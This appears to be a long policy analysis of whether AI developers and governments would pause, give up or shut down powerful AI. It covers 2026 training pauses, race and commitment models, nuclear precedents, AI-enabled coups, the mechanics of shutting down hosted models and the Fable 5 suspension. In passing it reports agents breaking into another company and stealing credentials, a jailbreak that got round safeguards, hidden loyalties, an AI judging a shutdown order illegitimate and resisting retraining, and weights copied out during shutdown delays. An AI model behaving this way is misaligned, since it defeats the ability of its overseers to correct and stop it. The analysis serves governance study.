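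Meta delayed the launch of one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in September while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was in effect offering the delay as proof that companies can make these decisions alone. Like the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, the delay shows that a company accepted a later launch, but not that it would shut down a system already in use.

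### Promises to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted that "Dario is right", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

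Both companies learned too late over the summer what their agents had done, and embedded evaluators could help with that problem. The evaluators might also tell outsiders about a danger that the company would prefer to keep quiet, but the promise gives them no power to stop anything. Coordination on speed is the step that would most change a company's incentives, because a company loses less ground if its rivals pause too. No company can do this alone, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI bound itself to it.

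On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor or a board committee might urge a company to stop a system, but the company could ignore that advice or abandon the accord.

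### How much willingness the record shows

| Case | What prompted it | What stopped | What kept running | Length and ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research model, July | Break-in at Hugging Face | All running versions of the model family | Customer products, GPT-5.6 Sol | Last version stopped on 29 July; weights kept in restricted storage |
| OpenAI, training pause, August | The break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for sale | Smaller training runs, evaluations, customer products | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August |
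| OpenAI, broader pause, September | Agent reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for programmers | Ended on 1 October after security tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its limits in internal tests | Public release planned for October | Existing products | OpenAI still cited it as held back in November |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude models reached real systems during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests, higher-risk training environments | Other training, customer products | Several weeks for the training environments |
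| Meta, Muse | Safety and security concerns | Launch of one model | Existing products | Launch delayed |

These companies sometimes stop valuable work. No government ordered the steps in the table, although one did order the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI abandoned one training run for good, delayed its largest one and gave up a planned release. It also became quicker to act. In the summer, almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting of agents on the internet and the decision to stop the tests. In September, OpenAI stopped the run in less than three hours, when the worst thing the agent had done was ask a chatbot some questions.

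But the stops were brief and partial. Even by OpenAI's own count, its two training pauses totalled about 25 days, or 7% of a year, and its products kept earning money throughout. Under the threshold model, even a company that cares only about its own gains and losses would make such short stops. The victim of the break-in could also complain to the police and perhaps sue, so OpenAI stood to bear an unusually large share of the damage.

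OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any public release, and the August pause was partly a response to what Astra might be able to do, so it is not quite accurate to say that companies act only after harm. Still, OpenAI took its first big steps after its agents had broken into another company, even though its staff had seen signs of trouble since May.

These cases can't show what OpenAI would do if a rival were racing ahead, because a company loses little competitive position by pausing while its competitors are also busy with repairs. Exame reports that models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had failed in similar ways within a few months. Anthropic also paused some of its own training in the same summer as OpenAI. Under its revised policy, Anthropic might not pause if a rival were racing ahead.

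On balance, these cases suggest that companies are willing to interrupt training and postpone launches for a few weeks. They are much weaker evidence that a company would permanently shut down a system customers already rely on, or leave one off for a year. No company in these cases withdrew a product already on sale.

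## Whether the holder of a decisive lead would give it up

When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it lost less than two weeks of work and could restart whenever it judged the risk acceptable. A government or company that stopped an AI system capable of overpowering every rival would lose much more. It would give up the ability to decide what happens to everyone else and its protection against enemies who might build a similar system, and it might never get either back.

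### How a lead becomes decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI, argues in *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could gain such an advantage and become a de facto world government, even if nobody planned it. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

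The argument is that if developers can make an AGI follow instructions reliably, somebody has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would then control the AGI and any later systems it helps to build. If the AGI speeds up AI research enough, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) soon follows. The project might then automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a comparable system. Nobody could then force the project to give power back, though it could still choose to, for example by publishing the weights or handing them to political leaders.

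Forethought admits that this is speculative. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much the project relies on outsiders. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if progress is gradual, other states can build their own systems and keep up. They add that a decisive military advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that protects nuclear powers from one another. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts out far stronger, can monitor it and can take it over.

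A leader with good intentions and no desire for world domination might still keep a decisive lead. If they trust their own intentions more than their rivals', they may think that giving up the system means leaving the future to somebody worse.

### Why rivals may not believe a promise to share

Suppose the leading state promises, before its system is ready, to share power afterwards. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why such promises can fail even when both sides would gain from a deal. The side that is growing stronger will later have the power and the motive to break its promise, and the other side knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

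In an invented example, everything the two states care about is worth 100 points in total, and the leader's system will be ready in a year.

1. If the rival attacks now, each side has an even chance of winning everything, and each loses 10 points in the fighting. Both therefore expect 40 points.
2. If the rival waits, the leader becomes strong enough to take 95 points and leave the rival 5.
3. The leader offers the rival 45 points for good if it does not attack, and would keep 55. Both sides prefer this to fighting.
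4. A year later, the leader can keep its promise and have 55 points or break it and have 95. Nobody is strong enough to punish it.
5. The rival foresees this. It expects 5 points from waiting and 40 from attacking, so it attacks.

Both sides would have preferred the deal, and neither has misjudged the other. The leader could give the rival something in advance, but if nearly all the value lies in the future, it has too little to give now. It would do better to give the rival a lasting way to enforce the promise, such as a switch that can stop the system.

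A leader that wants to give up its system needs a promise of safety from people who will then be stronger than it is. If it deletes its weights, a rival with a similar system may dominate it the following year. A ruler who has used the system against opponents may expect to go to prison after handing it over.

### When verification is enough

Katzke and Futerman ask whether the United States should race China to build superintelligence or agree to limits that also bind China. They argue that a US-led race would defeat its own purpose. China might attack the project before it was finished. If it did not, the developers might lose control of a rapidly improving system. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country too, which would make a coup far more likely.

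Whether two states can avoid such a race depends on how each would fare if it raced while the other held back. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. These payoffs are invented, and state A's comes first in each pair:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

In an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. With their numbers, the payoffs are:

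| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables differ only in the reward for racing alone, which is 12 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the assurance game. Let $q$ be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. In the assurance game, A expects $10q$ from holding back and $2q + (1-q)$ from racing, so it holds back when

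$$10q > 1 + q, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{1}{9}$$

A needs to be only about 11% confident that B will hold back, so even mediocre inspections could sustain the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, if q is the probability that B holds back, A expects $1 + 11q$ from racing, which is always more than the $10q$ it expects from holding back. Even if inspectors prove that B is holding back, A gains 2 points by cheating.

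Verification can help in a prisoner's dilemma if B can respond. Suppose inspectors catch A cheating with probability $v$, and B then races too, which leaves A with 1 point. Cheating is worth $12 - 11v$ to A on average, so A does better to hold back once $v$ is above about 18%. But this works only if B learns of the cheating early enough to catch up. If A gains a decisive advantage within weeks, even an accurate inspection report may come too late.

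Katzke and Futerman think the superintelligence race is an assurance game, because even the winner would probably suffer from one of the dangers they describe. A government that expects to avoid war and keep control of its system may disagree. Dario Amodei has argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* that this is a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either finishes. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Much of the disagreement about whether the race is an assurance game is therefore about the chance of losing control of AI.

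In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. If inspections cut the chance of China building it to 5%, the same government would stop. But once a state has built superintelligence and kept it under control for some time, much of the danger that made restraint attractive may seem to be over, while the advantage of having the system remains.

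Coe and Vaynman found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman use this work but are more hopeful about monitoring superintelligence projects, because these would need huge data centres that satellites can see, and states could keep those data centres separate from computers in military use. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread the training over many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

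### Close rivals leave less room for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to a losing team, where $e$ measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

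Suppose that there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth about $s - \Delta$ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

$$(1-e)s \geq s - \Delta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

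The leader chooses a safety level $s$ of $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead and $e$ is the enmity between teams. At full enmity ($e = 1$), each team finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A leader with a lead of 0.2 then chooses $s = 0.2$ and causes a disaster 80% of the time. With the same lead, the risk falls to 60% if enmity is 0.5, and the leader takes every precaution if enmity is 0.2 or less.

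The danger can also rise when there are more teams or when they know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Transparency about progress could therefore make matters worse if the teams have not also agreed to hold back.

In the model, a large lead is better because a team that is far ahead can slow down without losing. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* recommends at least a short monopoly on AGI partly for this reason, and suggests that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. But the model covers only how carefully a leader would finish building its AI, not whether the leader would later give it up, because a leader in the model can't stop for good or hand its AI to someone else.

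### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

A company can also reduce the pressure by promising to drop out. OpenAI's charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed this clause among the parts of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

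If rivals believed OpenAI's promise to stop competing, the leader would have one less competitor close behind and could take more care. But the promise applies only when OpenAI is about to lose, so keeping it would mean giving up much less than first place. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the rival shared its values and was close enough to AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

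It is unclear whether the promise still stands, so a rival would be unwise to count on it. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, published on 26 April. He wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise in June. Altman also promised in *Our principles* to be open about when and why OpenAI changes its principles, yet he did not mention this clause.

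In November 2026 OpenAI made a different commitment in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that OpenAI would rather do without superintelligence than let it take control of the future from people, and asked other leading developers to commit to the same, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI could keep this promise not to hand control to an AI and still hold a decisive lead over other people.

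NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". A company might feel this way in an assurance game, where it is willing to hold back if it can be sure that others will. OpenAI also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although this is commercially sensitive. Rivals would learn something about OpenAI's capabilities from this, but not enough to confirm that it had held back.

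### What states did with their most dangerous weapons

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium mining. The authority would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and settle the controls later.

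Each side asked the other to make itself vulnerable first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. They never agreed, so the United States kept its bombs, and its monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

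*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the Baruch Plan for lessons about other powerful technologies. It finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support may be fragile and cynical. It also finds that secrecy probably did harm, and that policymakers muddled through more than they followed a grand strategy. Two AI powers could easily repeat the dispute over who goes first, each wanting the other to open its data centres or delete its weights. The comparison is weaker on timing, because in 1946 the Soviet Union could refuse and expect to draw level within years, whereas a state facing a decisive AI lead might have only months to catch up. That state would then have more reason to accept a poor deal, and the leader would have less reason to offer a good one.

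South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs. Its government had secretly built six and begun a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered an end to the programme. The country dismantled the weapons and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, and international inspectors checked the records. Disarming made it easier for South Africa to end its isolation. The bombs had also lost most of their purpose by then, since the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola. Because the programme was secret, no customers or voters fought to keep it, whereas a profitable AI system used by millions would have many defenders. Many observers also suspect that the white government did not want to leave the bombs to its successors. An AI controller who expects to lose power might likewise prefer to delete the weights.

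After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine held about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, but it could not use them independently because Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American money to help with dismantling, and the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

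Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons that it could have physically kept in exchange for written promises that Russia later had the power and the motive to break. But Ukraine could not fire the missiles, so it did not surrender a working deterrent. It might have gained control of them with enough time and money, at the risk of sanctions or worse. The closest AI parallel is a country that hosts data centres for a foreign company but doesn't have the keys to decrypt the model. It could seize or destroy the machines, but could not run the system. An AI project leader who considered Ukraine's experience would probably ask for something harder to break than a written assurance.

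President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks and limited its research to defence. This helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States could accept that risk because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Its military also doubted how useful biological weapons would be, and officials worried that continued American work would encourage poorer countries to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

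Nixon's decision shows that a leading power can give up a dangerous technology on its own initiative if it has a good substitute. Having a substitute also made it easier for OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. But the owner of a decisive AI system would have a substitute only if it had another system that was equally powerful and safer. No state in these cases gave up a working advantage over all its rivals, so there is little direct historical evidence that anyone would.

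### Rulers who no longer need other people

Someone who decides to keep power has always needed other people's help, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take control in Moscow, but members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can replace soldiers, officials and researchers, the head of a state or company could build a workforce loyal only to them. Someone with access to the training process could also give a system a hidden loyalty, which it might build into its successors. Or a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into military networks.

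In November 2023, OpenAI's board backed down after nearly all employees threatened to leave. If obedient AI had done most of their work, the board could have ignored the threat. Relying less on staff would help a board that wanted to shut down a dangerous system against their wishes, but it would equally help a chief executive who wanted to keep the system running.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI to refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own leaders, seize power illegitimately. Katzke and Futerman compare this to wanting soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes such a rule and applies it to requests from Anthropic itself. Forethought's draft treaty for an international AGI project would require constraints that keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

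An AI that refuses some orders is not fully obedient, and it has to judge which orders are legitimate. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may both claim to have the law on their side. The AI could wrongly refuse a lawful order, or someone could persuade it that a coup is law enforcement. It might also decide that the person ordering a shutdown is a usurper and keep running.

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by letting the AI refuse to help but not letting it resist being shut down. A would-be dictator could then switch it off but could not make it work for them. However, if the legitimate government depends on the AI for its defence, plotters who control the switch could turn it off when the government most needs it. Whoever controls the training can also train it not to refuse, unless the AI resists retraining, in which case it is no longer corrigible. A controller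 who wants a coup could also use a different model that does not refuse.

The refusal therefore depends on the people and procedures that protect it. Davidson and colleagues want independent experts to check for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to powerful systems so that no small group can use them alone. These safeguards give people back some of the power to refuse, but they have to be in place before the controller becomes strong enough to remove them.

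### Sharing control before anyone leads

Two equal rivals may find it much easier to agree to share power before they know who will win. Suppose each values all of the world's future wealth at 100 points and half of it at 90, because extra wealth is less useful to someone who already has a lot. Before the race, a guaranteed half is worth 90 points, while an even chance of everything or nothing is worth 50. After the race, the winner would get 90 points by sharing and 100 by keeping everything, and so has a reason not to share.

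The winner in this example would lose only 10 points by sharing, so sharing would be the better choice if keeping everything carried more than a 10% chance of losing it all in a war or coup. This is probably the strongest reason to hope that a leader would share the benefits voluntarily. It is less convincing if the leader wants their own ideology to govern everyone, because they may then value governing half the world only half as much as governing all of it. Sharing wealth is also different from sharing control, since a country that receives generous payments from the leader still depends on the leader's willingness to continue them.

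Forethought's plan for an international project would share control as well. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide ordinary questions alone and the other members could never outvote it. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would have 15% of the votes between them, just enough to reach two-thirds with the United States.

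Under Forethought's proposal, half of the project's computers would be on American territory and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted weights, so none could use its part alone. The proposal acknowledges that the United States might not accept the switches, and suggests that each member could instead own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy them.

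The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought based the plan on Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964 under interim rules that gave the United States a majority of the votes. A permanent agreement ended that majority in 1973, so a leading power has kept to a plan to renegotiate its control. But satellites did not let the United States dominate the other members, and a country that had gained superintelligence before the talks would negotiate from a far stronger position. The draft treaty also has no fallback if the talks fail.

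The kill switches address the commitment problem because other members would not have to rely on an American promise. But those members would have to act while the switches still worked, since a country with a decisive advantage might seize the foreign data centres or build new ones. Its author supports the plan only tentatively, expects many details to be wrong, and has become more hesitant because AI may improve less explosively than the argument assumes.

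*AI 2040*, a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes a slower route that involves China from the start. The nonprofit calls this route Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, then spend a cautious decade working on how to align AI with human intentions while keeping the process reversible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime the linchpin of the plan.

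The plan would also make AI companies more transparent and spread power over more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If it worked, nobody would have a decisive lead to give up. But more controllers would have to agree before the world could shut down a dangerous kind of AI. In the race model, adding competitors can also increase the danger, so the limits on racing would have to hold while power spread.

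One proposal is for American and Chinese experts to work inside each other's laboratories under strict secrecy. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that this deal would hold if researchers found a way to run superintelligence on modest hardware. Both governments would then know the method, and each could use it secretly without large data centres for inspectors to find. As the reader pointed out, the deal would survive only if each government feared losing control so much that it would refuse to run the system even if the other might be secretly running it.

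## Stopping a model that runs in data centres

A controller that decides to shut a model down can rarely stop every copy with one command. Even when hosting is centralised, some copies are often in other companies' data centres.

In two disputes with the US government in 2026, Anthropic's ability to switch off its models depended on who ran the computers. In June Anthropic withdrew its newest model from customers within hours of a government order. At the same time, the Pentagon was running other Claude models on its own classified networks, and Anthropic could not switch those off.

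### From the order to the last copy

A request to a hosted model first reaches a gateway, a program that checks who is asking and which model they want. A router then sends the request to a replica, a running copy of the model. The quickest way to withdraw a model is to remove its name from the gateway's list of accepted models, so that new requests to the gateway get an error message. But the replicas remain in the chips' memory, ready to answer again as soon as somebody restores the name. They may also finish work they have already accepted, and they still receive any requests that bypass the gateway.

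Cancelling a customer's access key, a secret string of characters that the gateway recognises, cuts off only that customer. This is useful against a criminal who is misusing the model, but not against a fault in the model itself. If the owner has encrypted the stored weights, withdrawing the decryption key stops new replicas from starting, but replicas that have already loaded the weights keep running.

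Shutting down the replicas takes more care. Large services run them in several regions so that the failure of one data centre doesn't interrupt the service. In each region, a management program keeps a set number of replicas running and starts a new one whenever one fails. An engineer therefore has to set that number to zero in every region, or new replicas will replace the ones that are stopped. If the software doesn't respond, staff can cut the power to the machines, including the backup supply from batteries and generators. Both methods stop the replicas but leave the model's weights on disk.

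Many developers also sell their models through other companies' clouds, such as Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. These clouds have their own gateways and customer accounts, and often run the replicas themselves, so customers can still reach the model through them after the developer closes its own gateway. To cut off that access, the developer has to ask the cloud company to act, unless their contract lets the developer do it directly.

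A developer's staff may use copies of the model that never pass through the customers' gateway, such as research and test versions. Someone has to know that these copies exist before they can be shut down. OpenAI took nine days in July to find the last running version of its research model. An owner can search for forgotten copies by comparing the list of approved jobs with the busy chips, but a copy with little traffic is easy to overlook.

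Shutting down every copy of a model doesn't undo what its agents have already done. Programs they started on rented servers keep running, tasks they scheduled still happen, and passwords they stole still work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could stop its own agents, but only Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials. Some agent programs also switch to a different model when the usual one fails, so the task continues. Cleaning up requires good records of what each agent did and help from whoever owns the affected computers.

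### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners to defend software against attack.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both products for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order as an export control, a restriction on what may go to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls in this way.

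The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. The model had identified software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. The order gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic complied, although it thought the finding far too minor to justify a recall.

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both products from everyone. A host can block all its users without knowing anything about them, but to block only some of them, it needs records that it may not have.

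Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. A blog post of the same title by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) records when his own access ended. At 9:01 pm he could still use Fable 5 through Anthropic's chat website and its coding tool. He then ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute through the service for programmers. The last reply came just before 9:58 pm, and at 9:59 pm he got an error message telling him to use an older model, Opus 4.8, instead. His access ended about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

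The log covers one account on one interface, so other customers may have lost access earlier or later. Much of the delay probably came before engineers could act, while lawyers read the order and managers chose how to obey it. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds for stopping a job excludes this kind of delay, because it starts when somebody gives the instruction.

A few hours made little difference with a model that was not resisting, but they could matter a great deal if a model were trying to escape. In 4 hours and 38 minutes, a one-gigabit-per-second connection can move about 2.1 terabytes. That is enough for a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, so a very large model could have been copied out of the building before the managers' meeting ended. Limits on outgoing traffic, or an alarm for large transfers, would give the owner more time.

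Anthropic ended customers' access but did not shut the model down in the strict sense. It kept the weights, since the same products came back in July, and it probably ran some copies internally throughout the suspension. The order, as Anthropic described it, did not stop American employees from using the model. Anthropic also developed and tested a new safeguard during the suspension, which would have been hard without running Fable 5.

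### What users lost and how they got it back

Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. They lost the model after three days of access, but kept Opus 4.8 and all the other Claude models. Programs that called Fable 5 by name stopped working until somebody changed them. The suspension also affected customers who did not deal directly with Anthropic. Vercel, which sends its customers' requests to models from many developers, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and said it did not know whether access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

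The defenders who used Mythos 5 probably lost more. According to Anthropic, no other model could find and exploit software flaws as effectively, so they had no equal substitute. But three days was too short even for them to come to depend on the model as hospitals or banks might after years of use.

The suspension may not have denied attackers anything. Anthropic gave the task in the Amazon report to several weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, anyone who wanted that particular help could still get it elsewhere while Fable 5 was unavailable.

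The ban ended in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of American organisations. It came back first, presumably because Anthropic could tell who was using it. Meanwhile, the company worked with the government on an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

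The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, almost three weeks after the order, starting with its own services. It had to turn Fable 5 back on separately in the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the restart went through the same layers as a shutdown would.

A filter against one kind of request had replaced a block on the whole model, so Anthropic could sell the model again and the government had a specific answer to the report that had worried it. The filter would have done nothing about a fault in the model's aims, because such a fault might show up in any task.

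The episode shows that a hosting company can quickly obey an order it disagrees with. It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would have withdrawn the model on its own initiative. The company said publicly that the order was probably a misunderstanding and immediately began working to restore access. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process for doing so.

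### Claude on classified networks

The Fable 5 order worked because Anthropic both made the model and controlled customers' access to it. The Pentagon's use of Claude split these roles. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and the recipient runs it. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through partners' platforms since March 2025. Palantir, a data analytics company, gave Anthropic its route to classified users, according to Built In.

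In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing law.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

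The same orders told Anthropic to keep its service going for the time being, evidently because the government wanted to drop the supplier but was not ready to do without its model. Hegseth announced that the company would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Anthropic had already offered to help with a smooth transition and to keep its models available for as long as necessary.

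### Who could switch it off

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memo that justified the designation. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change how it behaved during a military operation if Anthropic thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines. In a declaration to the court on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

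Anthropic replied that it could not do this. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business, told the court that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and cannot see what military users ask. A deployed model does not change by itself. To replace one, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone installs it. Claude Gov includes a program that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't intervene. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its contractual limits on military use. The company repeated the main point to a federal appeals court in April, in a filing covered by Newsday.

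The government soon stopped arguing that there was a remote switch. Michael's next declaration, a week after the first, discussed only the risk in future updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that they feared Anthropic might deliver a subtly altered new version. By August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was treating Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

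If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in Claude Gov, it could warn the Pentagon and refuse to supply further copies, but only the Pentagon and its contractors could stop the ones already running. Anthropic might not learn that something was going wrong, since it can't see how the military uses the model. The Pentagon could stop its own copies but would need a legal order to affect the public versions of Claude, so nobody could stop every copy alone.

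An invented example shows how such a split can reduce the chance of stopping every copy. Suppose that in a real emergency there is a 60% chance that the developer would stop its copies and a 50% chance that the military would stop its own, and that neither decision affects the other. The chance that both act, and so stop all the copies, is 30%. If either side could stop every copy, the chance would be 80%.

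But letting either side stop everything also makes unnecessary stops more likely. Suppose that in a false alarm each side independently has a 5% chance of ordering a stop. The chance of losing every copy is 0.25% if both have to act and 9.75% if one is enough. An army that relies on the model in combat has good reason to dislike the second arrangement, especially since an enemy might also find a way to trigger a stop.

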